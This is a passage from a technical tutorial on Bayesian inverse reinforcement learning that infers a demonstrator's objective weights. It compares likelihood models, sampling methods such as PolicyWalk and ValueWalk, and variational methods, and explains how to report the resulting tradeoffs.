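For a fixed policy, then, Q is linear in w. The optimal Q-value is the largest of these over all policies:

Q(s, a; w) = max over π of w·q^π(s, a)

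The optimal Q-value is a maximum of linear functions of the weights w, so it is convex. With two objectives, its graph consists of straight pieces that can only bend upwards, and each bend marks a weight at which the best policy changes. Choi and Kim prove convexity for reward functions in general, and note that a given policy is optimal for the rewards that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. An analyst who has stored the vector returns of every policy that is optimal for some w can find the Q-value for any w by taking the largest weighted sum, which saves a lot of computation because no further planning is needed.

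The shape of Q also determines how many peaks the likelihood can have. Every route in choices 1 and 2 ends the trip, so each Q-value is a single straight line. The log-likelihood is then a linear function minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. This is always concave, so it cannot have two separate peaks. If an action leads to further choices, its Q-value may bend upwards, and two separate peaks are no longer ruled out.

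Suppose the courier can take a route with return (0.6, 0.6) now, or wait one step and then face choice 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the route now scores 0.6 whatever w is. Waiting scores 0.9 × max(w, 1 − w), a V-shaped function with a minimum of 0.45 at w = 1/2. Waiting is better only when w is above 2/3 or below 1/3. A courier that waits therefore strongly prefers one of the two objectives, but the wait does not reveal which one.

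The probability of waiting is 0.82 at w = 0 and w = 1, and 0.32 at w = 1/2. If the analyst starts from a uniform prior and sees the courier wait four times, the posterior density at w = 0 or w = 1 is 42 times the density at w = 1/2. The posterior mean is 1/2, the weight at which waiting is least probable.

In this example the second peak comes from missing data. If the analyst also sees the courier take A after waiting, the peak at w = 0 disappears, since a courier with that weight would take A less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger problems usually leave more of the policy unobserved. Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior as "typically multimodal", and having several peaks makes it harder to sample.

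### Three versions of the likelihood

The likelihood with optimal Q-values contains a mismatch. It assumes that the courier chooses noisily, but that when deciding whether to wait, the courier expects to choose perfectly afterwards. Soft Q-values bring the plan into line with the behaviour by replacing the maximum over later actions with a smooth version of it:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

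V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

Here r(s, a) is the weighted reward for the step, s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. The demonstrator chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, with Q_soft in place of Q. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a demonstrator behaves this way if it maximises its reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, equal to 1/β times the entropy of its choice at each step.

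Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the chooser prefers randomness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) describes models in which the chooser privately sees a random addition to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the additions are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard model for extreme values), the choices follow Boltzmann probabilities for an analyst who cannot see the additions. The courier makes no mistakes in these models, but it may know about something the analyst has no record of, such as a traffic jam. A future choice is worth more than its best option appears to be worth today, because the courier will know more when it chooses.

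Maximum-entropy methods assign a probability to the whole trajectory. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, normalised over all routes. The paper's example has three equally good paths between two places, two of which share a first step. The method gives each path a probability of one third. With optimal Q-values, the first step is an even choice between two branches, so the separate path gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Soft Q-values give each path one third again, because having two good continuations makes the shared branch more valuable.

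*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that soft Q-values and whole trajectories give exactly the same likelihood when the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two likelihoods differ slightly.

Neither method describes a courier that expects to make mistakes and dislikes the prospect, but the model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does. Its agent also chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but it values an action by averaging over its own noisy future choices, with no bonus. The table gives the probability of waiting under all four models.

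| Likelihood | w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Soft Q-values | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Whole trajectories | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Averaging over own mistakes | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

At w = 2/3, soft Q-values make waiting more attractive than optimal Q-values do, while averaging over mistakes makes it less attractive. Soft Q-values count future noise in favour of waiting, although people often describe them as the values of a demonstrator that expects its own future noise. With optimal Q-values, a wait is 2.5 times as probable at w = 1 as at w = 1/2. With whole trajectories it is only 1.7 times as probable, so the wait is weaker evidence of a strong preference.

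Skalse and Abate defend soft Q-values with the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who might miss a connection may sensibly prefer the direct train. However, the entropy bonus favours the direct train only if that journey offers many acceptable ways to proceed. If the traveller just sits on the train until it arrives, the direct journey gets no bonus, but the route with changes does. Evans and colleagues' model fits this traveller better.

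Optimal Q-values therefore seem best for a demonstrator that plans carefully but slips when acting, and they are conveniently piecewise linear in the weights. Soft Q-values suit a demonstrator that responds to things the analyst cannot see. If every action ends the task, as in choices 1 and 2, all four models agree.

A likelihood over whole trajectories suits someone who picks a complete route in advance. Ziebart and colleagues tested such a model on the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under their model covered 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, against 77.3 per cent with optimal Q-values. This gain was small, but their model also gave the drivers' routes nearly three times the probability on average. Some of the gain in probability may come from the normaliser, because they summed only over reasonably good routes to save time.

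A weakness of both soft Q-values and whole trajectories is that the probabilities depend on how the analyst draws the map. If the analyst splits one of the three equal paths into two identical lanes, each of the four paths gets a probability of a quarter. The path that branches off separately therefore drops from a third to a quarter, even though it hasn't changed. With optimal Q-values, its probability stays at a half.

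Scoring whole trajectories can also give wrong predictions when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a goal worth 1 by a long safe path or try a shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The simple extension of the trajectory formula multiplies the exponential of each trajectory's return by the probability of its transitions. This only halves the weight of the successful shortcut, and the failed shortcut counts as a separate trajectory with almost no weight. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the formula predicts that it will favour the shortcut, although the shortcut is far worse on average. An analyst who used this formula on a careful courier would have to explain its detour some other way, such as by a liking for the streets along the route.

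In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note that a person in a random environment cannot choose a trajectory in advance. They use soft Q-values for demonstrations.

### Only the product of β and w matters

Lengthening the weight vector also has the same effect as raising β over several steps, because doubling every weight doubles every optimal Q-value and the likelihood contains Q only as βQ. Weights of (0.6, 0.4) with β = 5 give the same probabilities as weights of (3, 2) with β = 1, so the two cannot be distinguished from any amount of behaviour. van der Laan and colleagues state the same result for the scale of the reward and the temperature, 1/β, and set the temperature to 1. Ziebart and colleagues have no β, so the length of their weight vector serves the same purpose. If the weights must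 lie on the simplex, βw = (3, 2) implies w = (0.6, 0.4) and β = 5.

The result holds for soft Q-values only if the bonus in the recursion is 1/β times the entropy, as in the formula above. Then doubling the rewards and halving β doubles both the reward and the bonus, and the choice probabilities stay the same. Ghosal and colleagues print a version that omits the factor of 1/β from the entropy but keeps β in the choice rule.

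In the waiting example, the correct recursion gives a probability of waiting of 0.47 both with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and β = 5 and with weights of (1, 1) and β = 2.5. The printed recursion gives 0.91 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The printed formula may be only a slip in the text, but anyone who copied it would get weights that depend on the scale of the rewards for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator.

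The result also weakens Ramachandran and Amir's argument that rewards can be scaled down without harm. Their guarantee of fast sampling requires the largest reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of states N grows. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the shrinking is harmless if the expert is perfect. But if β stays fixed while the rewards shrink, the model describes an expert that chooses almost at random. In the setting of their proof, the evidence can then change the relative probability of any two reward functions by at most a fixed factor, however large N is. The guarantee therefore covers cases in which the posterior stays fairly close to the uniform prior.

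Fixing the sum of the weights does not always separate w from β. Choice 1 depends on w and β only through β(2w − 1), so the record of 15 A and 5 B shows only that this quantity is about 1.1. The estimate w = 0.61 assumed that β was 5, and a different β would have given a different weight.

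## Computing the posterior

With two objectives, the analyst can compute the posterior on a grid. For each value of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, they multiply the prior by the likelihood, then divide each of the 101 products by their sum. For the courier that took A 15 times in 20, with β = 5 and a uniform prior, w has a posterior mean of 0.617 and a standard deviation of 0.054. Steps of 0.1 give nearly the same answer, 0.616 and 0.051, but the steps must not be much wider than the posterior. After 2,000 trips in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 0.005, and the grid with steps of 0.1 puts practically all the probability on w = 0.6.

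The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of objectives. The last column of the table assumes that each likelihood takes a tenth of a second to compute, which is plausible if the analyst has to redo the planning for every weight vector.

| Objectives | Points, steps of 0.05 | Points, steps of 0.01 | Time, steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 101 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 231 | 5,151 | 9 minutes |
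| 4 | 1,771 | 176,851 | 5 hours |
| 5 | 10,626 | 4,598,126 | 5 days |
| 10 | 10,015,005 | 4.3 × 10¹² | 13,500 years |

A grid is therefore a good choice for two to four objectives. It also shows every peak wider than the spacing, and it is finished once every point has been evaluated, so nobody has to judge whether it has run long enough. With more objectives, nearly all the points fall where the posterior is negligible, so sampling is better.

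### A random walk over weights

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples with a random walk that, in the long run, spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this by repeating three steps:

1. From the current weights w, draw a proposal w′ from some distribution g(w′ | w).
2. Compute the ratio r = [p(w′) L(w′) g(w | w′)] / [p(w) L(w) g(w′ | w)], where p is the prior and L the likelihood.
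3. Move to w′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay, and record w again.

The probability of the behaviour, p(behaviour), cancels from the ratio, but the normaliser of the Boltzmann model is part of L and remains. The two g terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other, and they cancel if the proposal is symmetric.

Suppose the walk is at w = 0.6 and proposes 0.7 with a symmetric step. The probability of taking A is 0.731 at the current weight and 0.881 at the proposed one. With a uniform prior,

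r = (0.881¹⁵ × 0.119⁵) / (0.731¹⁵ × 0.269⁵) = 0.28

so the walk moves with probability 0.28. The opposite proposal, from 0.7 to 0.6, always succeeds. As a result the walk spends about 3.6 times as long near 0.6 as near 0.7, which is the ratio of the two posterior densities.

Step size matters a great deal in practice. The sampler rejects most large steps because they land on improbable weights, while the small steps it accepts barely change the weights. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of 16 weights for 500 rounds. Even if the sampler accepted every proposal, each weight would typically move by only 0.22, although its prior has a standard deviation of 1. The paper describes the weights as accurately recovered, but it also reports an average distance of 1.355 between the true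 and inferred weight vectors after scaling each to length 1. This distance corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, close to the 90 degrees or so that typically separates two unrelated directions. Small steps are probably not the only cause. In a shorter run, steps ten times as large did no better, and two of the eight object colours were missing from the test grid, so the behaviour gave no direct evidence about their weights.

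### Keeping the walk inside the simplex

A Gaussian step from w = 0.98 can easily end at 1.03. The prior is zero there, so r is zero, and the walk stays at 0.98 and records that value again. Redrawing the proposal until it lands inside the prior's range biases the result unless the g terms account for it. If proposals are uniform within 0.1 of the current weight, for example, half of those made from w = 1 fall outside the range. A walk that redraws them moves away from the edge twice as often as it should, and under a flat posterior it gives w = 1 half the correct density.

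With many objectives, nearly every point in the simplex is close to an edge. Under a uniform prior over ten objectives, the smallest weight averages 0.01, so most steps of a useful size leave the simplex. The usual solution is to run the random walk on an unbounded scale. For two objectives, this is the log-odds, ln(w/(1 − w)). For more, it can be the logarithm of each weight's ratio to the last weight, as *A hierarchical Bayesian approach for estimating the origin of a mixed population* (2008) uses for proportions that sum to one.

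Equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in w, so the acceptance ratio needs a correction factor. *Signature-Informed Selection Detection* (2025) lists the factors for common transformations. For log-odds, the factor is w(1 − w) at the proposed point divided by w(1 − w) at the current point. For the move from 0.6 to 0.7, it is 0.21/0.24 = 0.875, which lowers the acceptance probability from 0.28 to 0.245. For K objectives, w(1 − w) becomes the product of all K weights.

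Leaving out the correction lowers every parameter of a Dirichlet prior by one. A (6, 4) prior becomes (5, 3), which raises the mean of w from 0.6 to 0.625. The uniform prior, (1, 1), becomes (0, 0), which is not a probability distribution because its integral is infinite near both w = 0 and w = 1. The data don't fix this, because the likelihood under the Boltzmann model never reaches zero. For the courier that took A and then D, the likelihood at w = 0 and at w = 1 is still about 1 per cent of its maximum. These endpoints are infinitely far away on the log-odds scale, so the walk eventually drifts towards one of them and spends a growing share of its time far out in that direction, although a short run may look normal.

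Simulation can catch such mistakes. The analyst draws a weight from the prior, simulates a courier with that weight, runs the sampler and records the true weight's rank among the samples. If the code is right, over many repetitions the true weight is equally likely to have any rank, and a 90 per cent credible interval contains it 90 per cent of the time. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) gives three derivations of a transformation for a version of the simplex, deliberately not all correct, and uses this procedure to find the errors. For a handful of weights, the check takes little computation.

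### Dirichlet proposals

Drawing the proposal from a Dirichlet distribution with its mean at the current weights also keeps it inside the simplex. This proposal is not symmetric, so the g terms do not cancel. With a concentration of 20, they multiply the ratio for the move from 0.6 to 0.7 by 0.83, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.23.

These proposals work badly near the boundary. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (Xue, Zito and Miller, 2024) shows that a Dirichlet whose mean is close to the boundary concentrates either at its mean or extremely close to the boundary. For example, if w is 0.001 and the concentration is 5, about 90 per cent of proposals are below one ten-billionth. The walk can then take a very long time to return to the middle, which is a problem for any demonstrator that nearly ignores one of its objectives.

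Xue and colleagues compared four rules on known target distributions between 0 and 1, using 100 runs of 10,000 steps each. A fixed concentration of 5 worked for a uniform target but did not converge on one concentrated near zero. A fixed variance of 0.1 was worse, because a distribution of this kind can have that variance only if its mean lies between about 0.113 and 0.887. The walk could not leave that range, yet on most targets its successive samples looked acceptably independent. Their own rule picks the distribution with the highest density at the current point among all those with a given spread. It converged on both targets, as did a simpler rule that shrinks the standard deviation near the edges.

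### Deciding when to stop

A walk that starts in an improbable region needs time to leave it, so analysts discard the first steps, called burn-in or warm-up. They also run several walks, or chains, from different starting points and compare them, usually with a statistic called R̂. *Nested R̂* (2021) describes R̂ as the total standard deviation across all chains divided by the standard deviation expected within one. If the chains agree, R̂ is close to 1.

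Successive samples resemble each other, so 10,000 steps contain less information than 10,000 independent draws. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would be as informative. If the correlation between samples is 0.9 at one step, 0.81 at two and so on, 10,000 steps contain about as much information as 526 independent draws. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) warns that a small R̂ is not enough without an adequate effective sample size. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) gives the recommended thresholds as R̂ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400 for every parameter. For the courier, 400 independent draws would estimate the posterior mean with a standard error of 0.003, a small fraction of the posterior's width.

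Neither number helps if every chain misses the same peak. For the courier that can wait for a better choice, the waits produce a peak at each end of the range. After four waits, a walk with moderate steps still occasionally crosses between the peaks. After forty, the density at the peaks is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ times the density at w = 1/2, and a walk with small steps would not cross in any practical number of steps. If half the chains start at each end, R̂ is about 20 and the problem is obvious. But if they all start at w = 0.9, they agree on a mean of about 0.97 and every diagnostic looks good. *Mini-batch Tempered MCMC* (2017) notes more generally that trapped chains can appear to have reached equilibrium.

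The standard remedy is tempering, which raises the posterior density to a power below 1 to flatten the valley between peaks. A power of 0.1 would reduce the ratio after forty waits to 42, the same as after four waits without tempering. In parallel tempering, several chains run at different powers and occasionally swap positions, so the chain at full power can reach a peak that a flatter chain has found. The method needs careful tuning, according to *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020). It can also fail when one peak is narrower than another, because flattening shrinks the narrow peak's share by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026)). With only a few weights, there are easier options, such as starting chains at points across the simplex or occasionally proposing a fresh draw from the prior.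 For the waiting courier, about one such draw in twenty lands within 0.05 of the opposite end.

### PolicyWalk and the cost of planning

Each step of the walk needs the optimal Q-values at the proposed weights to compute the likelihood. If every action ends the task, as in choices 1 and 2, these Q-values are weighted sums. Otherwise the analyst has to solve a planning problem for every proposal, including those the walk rejects. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that planning in a complicated environment can require training a neural network for hours, and that a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times.

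Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the cost by reusing the previous plan. It walks on a grid of reward vectors:

1. Pick a random reward vector and find its optimal policy π with policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to better actions.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward vector on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the proposed rewards.
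4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, run policy iteration again, starting from π.
5. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and return to step 2.

Step 3 takes little compute because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Suppose w is 0.7 and the courier's best plan is to wait and then take A, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the proposed w is 0.72, A is still the better route after waiting, and the new value is 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. If the proposed w is 0.48, B becomes the better route, so the policy changes and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.468. Small steps rarely change the policy by much, so a few rounds of policy iteration are usually enough.

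Even so, PolicyWalk slows down quickly as the number of states grows. Bajgar and colleagues timed it on square grid worlds with 9, 36 and 144 states, where each effective sample took 0.86, 9.0 and 246 seconds respectively. With 144 states, 400 effective samples would take about 27 hours.

### The theorem on rapid mixing

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that PolicyWalk converges in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of states, N. The proof relies on an earlier result about walks on a cube, which bounds the number of steps by a constant times

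n² d² a² e^(2c) log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of unknowns, d is half the width of the cube, a is the steepest slope of the log-posterior and ε is the permitted error. The important quantity is c, which measures how far the log-posterior is from being concave. A concave function has no valleys to trap the walk, so its c is zero. For a uniform prior on rewards between −R_max and R_max, the proof gives

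c = 2βN R_max / (1 − γ)

The theorem requires R_max to shrink in proportion to 1/N because the bound would be exponential in N if c grew with N. At fixed β, this makes the demonstrator less rational in larger worlds. With 100 states and rewards of at most 0.01, β = 5 describes the same demonstrator as β = 0.05 with rewards of up to 1. At β = 0.05 on that larger reward scale, a courier that cared only about speed would take A 51 per cent of the time. To keep the demonstrator equally reliable, β would have to grow in proportion to N, but then c would grow too and the bound would again be exponential.

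The theorem is limited in two other ways. Its proof uses N for both the number of states and the number of observed actions, so it does not cover a long record in a small world. The constant e^(2c) is also enormous. With β = 5, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1/N, c is 100 and the constant is about 7 × 10⁸⁶. Real runs may converge far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this, so the diagnostics are still needed.

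The earlier result is more useful for weights. In choices 1 and 2 the log-likelihood is concave, so with a uniform prior c is zero and the walk over w converges quickly without any assumption about the size of the rewards. When actions lead to further choices, as waiting does, c may be positive and the guarantee weakens.

### Planning once and storing the returns

An analyst who knows the objectives can do all the planning before the walk and store the resulting vector returns. For the waiting courier, three vectors are enough: (0.6, 0.6) for leaving at once, (0.9, 0) for waiting and then taking A, and (0, 0.9) for waiting and then taking B.

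In general, the analyst needs the returns of every policy that is optimal for some w. *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) defines this collection as a finite set, the convex coverage set. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that there are often infinitely many such policies, especially if policies can be random. But in a finite decision process the analyst can leave out random policies, because the return of a random policy is an average of the returns of deterministic ones and so never has a higher weighted sum than the best of them.

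The normaliser also includes the Q-values of suboptimal actions, so the returns of complete optimal policies are not enough to compute it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes *convex hull value iteration*, a method by Barrett and Narayanan that stores, for each action in each state, a set of vectors that yields the optimal Q-value for every w. The method builds these sets backwards by pooling the vectors of all the actions available in each possible next state, averaging over next states by their probabilities, discounting the result and adding the immediate reward vector. It keeps only vectors that are best for some w.

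Computing a likelihood then takes only multiplication and comparison. With 5 objectives and 50 vectors for each of 4 actions in 100 visited states, it takes 100,000 multiplications, which typically run in well under a millisecond. At that speed, the grid for four objectives takes a few minutes at most instead of five hours.

The sets can become very large in big worlds with many objectives, and the analyst may then have to use only some of the vectors. A missing vector can only make a Q-value too low, so the computed value is a lower limit. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, by following value iteration round by round, that the optimal value is convex in w, which gives an upper limit. If the analyst has planned at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, the Q-value at 0.5 cannot exceed the average of the Q-values at those two weights. Where the two limits are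 far apart, it is worth planning at another weight. Even an error of 0.1 in the gap between two actions' Q-values, repeated over 20 identical choices at β = 5, can change the likelihood by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Stored returns work only for likelihoods that use optimal Q-values. Soft Q-values are not maxima of linear functions, so they must be recomputed for each weight vector. The 16-weight sampler, for example, runs 100 rounds of soft value iteration for each one.

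### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

If nobody knows the objectives, there are no vector returns to store, and recent work avoids the planning in other ways. Mandyam and colleagues' method estimates the likelihood from tasks with known rewards. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, walks over Q-values and works out the rewards from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

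where s′ is the next state. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going back takes one subtraction per action. If the walk proposes a Q-value of 0.63 for waiting and 0.7 for the best route afterwards, the reward for waiting must be 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.

The likelihood uses the proposed Q-values and the prior uses the rewards. Because the walk is over Q-values but the prior is over rewards, the density must also be corrected by the determinant of a matrix built from γ and the transition probabilities. This correction serves the same purpose as the factor of 0.875 for log-odds. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made little difference to their samples.

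All these steps have usable gradients if a smooth function replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to propose points that are distant but still probable. It needed 0.20, 0.71 and 0.77 seconds per effective sample on the grid worlds with 9, 36 and 144 states. PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals needed 18 seconds at 144 states. The better proposals therefore explain part of the improvement over the 246 seconds, and the change to Q-values explains the rest.

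Without modification, ValueWalk does not suit a problem with known objectives, because most sets of Q-values do not correspond to any weights. If the proposed Q-value for waiting had been 0.70, the implied reward would have been 0.07. No w could produce that reward, because waiting earns nothing on either objective.

### Variational methods

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a family of distributions that is easy to handle, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. This is much faster, but the approximation can only take a shape that the family allows. A single Gaussian fitted to the waiting courier's posterior after forty waits would usually cover one peak and miss the other.

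Chan and van der Schaar applied the idea in AVRIL. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second gives a single estimate of the Q-values. Training fits the second network to the demonstrator's actions and keeps the first close to the prior. A third term in the training objective, weighted by λ, penalizes disagreement between the two. One training run replaces the repeated planning. On simulated control tasks, AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes, while ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours.

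AVRIL's posterior is too narrow because it ties the rewards to a single set of Q-values, although many different sets may fit the behaviour. The result also depends heavily on λ. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried several values of λ in a world with nine states. At 0.1 the posterior was essentially the prior, and at 0.5 the uncertainty about eight of the nine rewards almost vanished.

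QVIRL fits a Gaussian distribution over the Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derives the distribution of rewards from the equation that ValueWalk uses. The maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian that has about the same mean and variance. Training took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core, except in the tests on Atari games.

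Bajgar and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 random grid worlds with 64 states each. The demonstrator provided five sequences of five actions at β = 2. For AVRIL, the researchers chose the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on separate worlds. The distance in the table is the average amount rewards would have to shift to turn a method's posterior into ValueWalk's. The last column gives the true return of the policy that is best for the posterior mean, on a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and the optimal policy earns 100.

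| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Log-density of true reward | Distance from ValueWalk | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 0.49 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | 1.70 | −22.2 |

AVRIL is overconfident, since its intervals miss the true reward almost half the time. QVIRL's coverage is closer to 90 per cent than ValueWalk's, but this does not make QVIRL more accurate, because it approximates the posterior that ValueWalk samples from. ValueWalk's coverage may fall slightly short because the states with the highest rewards always ended the episode in the test worlds, while the prior treated all states alike.

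Good coverage is also easy to achieve here, because the true rewards came from the same distribution as the prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would have covered 90 per cent of them too. Its log-density would have been about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's, because 25 actions give little information about 64 rewards. The returns are better evidence that ValueWalk and QVIRL learned something useful.

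All three methods infer a separate reward for every state, which is much harder than inferring a few weights. With two or three known objectives and stored returns, an analyst could compute the posterior on a grid in seconds for a world of this size. A variational method is worth using for weights mainly when planning takes so much computation that the analyst cannot compute even a modest set of policies.

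## What the posterior says about tradeoffs, and how to act on it

Even a demonstrator that never makes a mistake may reveal little about its weights. If the courier always takes A in choice 1, then with a very high β and a uniform prior, the posterior for w is zero below 1/2 and flat above it. A unit of speed is worth w/(1 − w) units of safety, so the analyst learns only that this exchange rate is above 1. If the courier also always takes D in choice 2, the posterior narrows to the earlier range of 1/2 to 2/3, which puts the exchange rate between 1 and 2.

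With three objectives, the thresholds become straight lines across the triangle of weights. Suppose gentle handling is the third objective, and the courier prefers a unit of speed to a unit of safety and a unit of safety to a unit of handling. These preferences leave a sixth of the triangle, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference in score between two routes is linear in the weights, so a route that scores highest at all three corners also scores highest everywhere between them.

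In larger problems the analyst may have overlooked a policy, which makes the region too large. Lu and colleagues rely on Roijers's theorem that the largest improvement still available over a set of known policies always occurs at a corner weight. The analyst therefore needs to plan only at the corners of the region, because if no new policy beats the demonstrator's there, none beats it inside.

This holds when the analyst knows the demonstrator's whole policy. A partial record can leave a region in several separate pieces. For example, if a perfectly rational courier waits for a better choice, the weight could be below 1/3 or above 2/3.

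### Which choices are informative

A perfect demonstrator's choice narrows the range of w only if the threshold between the two options falls inside that range. For routes with returns (1, 0) and (0, x), the threshold is w = x/(1 + x). Once the analyst knows that w is above 1/2, they learn nothing by offering half a unit of safety, because the threshold is 1/3. Offering three units puts the threshold at 3/4, so either choice halves the range. Ten such halvings would narrow the range from 0.5 to about 0.0005. If one route is better on both objectives, it is the better choice under every weight vector, so choosing it gives no information about w.

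An analyst who only observes is limited to the choices that come up. If every safe route in the city offers either one or two units of safety for a unit of speed, the observed choices can show at most which of three ranges contains w.

### Reporting the exchange rate

It is best to plot the weights together before plotting them one at a time, because separate histograms can hide the main finding. Ramachandran and Amir did this for their sampler with scatter plots of the sampled rewards of two states. Suppose a driver cares about time, fuel and safety, and on every observed road a unit of time saved comes with a unit of fuel saved. The driver's choices then depend on the time and fuel weights only through their sum. If the record fixes that sum at 0.6, a uniform prior leaves each of the two weights equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. From the two histograms alone, the analyst seems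 to know very little. On a joint plot, the samples fall on a line, and at every point on that line, saving a unit of time and a unit of fuel together is worth 1.5 units of safety.

Exchange rates are easier to interpret than weights, but averaging them is risky. When w is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the probability that the exchange rate exceeds r is 2/(1 + r). This probability falls so slowly as r grows that the mean exchange rate is infinite. The mean of a set of samples is still finite, but it typically rises by about 4.6 with every tenfold increase in the number of samples. Inverting the rate doesn't help, because the mean value of a unit of safety is then 0.39 units of speed, which corresponds to an exchange rate of 2.6 instead of infinity.

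Medians avoid this. The median of w is 0.75, the median exchange rate is 3, and the median of its inverse is 1/3, so all three agree. A 90 per cent credible interval for the rate runs from 1.1 to 39.

The median still depends on the prior because the likelihood is flat above 1/2. If the prior is instead uniform when safety is measured in numbers ten times larger, the median rate in the original units falls from 3 to 2.1. The lower limit stays at 1. A report should therefore give the limits that the behaviour sets as well as the median and interval, so readers can see how much the prior contributed.

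For a decision-maker, the most useful number may be the probability that each policy is best, which is the share of posterior samples that favour it. If the analyst has seen only choice 1, route C is better than D with probability 2/3. This probability doesn't measure how much a wrong choice would lose, so the analyst should also report the expected loss. Compared with always taking the better route, choosing C loses 0.08 on average and choosing D loses 0.33.

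### Uncertainty that more data would not remove

A posterior can be wide because the record is short or because the recorded choices don't separate the objectives. Counting every observation a hundred times and recomputing the posterior helps distinguish the two. For the courier that took A 15 times in 20, this makes the posterior about ten times narrower, so a longer record would help. For the driver, the weight on time still ranges from 0 to 0.6. Only a different kind of road, such as a fast one that burns more fuel, would separate time from fuel.

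Even an analyst who knew the weights exactly could not be certain of a noisy demonstrator's next choice. At w = 0.6 and β = 5, for example, the courier takes B 27 per cent of the time.

### Acting on the average weights

The purpose of inferring weights is often to let another agent, the apprentice, act on them. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss, so the apprentice does not need to plan for every reward in the posterior.

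For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so a policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The policy that does best under the average reward therefore has the highest average value. It also has the lowest average loss, because the loss is the optimal value for the true reward minus the value of the apprentice's policy, and the optimal value does not depend on what the apprentice does. When the unknowns are weights, the apprentice only needs to plan once, with the posterior mean of w.

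Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every p-norm of the vector of losses from all starting states. The 1-norm is the sum of the losses, and the 2-norm is the vector's Euclidean length. The proof covers only the sum, and the theorem can fail for the 2-norm. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and there are two starting places. One offers (1.1, 0) or (0, 1), and the other offers (1, 0) or (0, 1.1). The mean weights favour the two routes worth 1.1. Whichever w is true, these routes lose 1 point in one place and nothing in the other. Taking the first route in both places gives a higher average total loss, 1.05 against 1, but a lower average 2-norm, 0.74 against 1. This is a minor flaw, since the sum is usually what matters.

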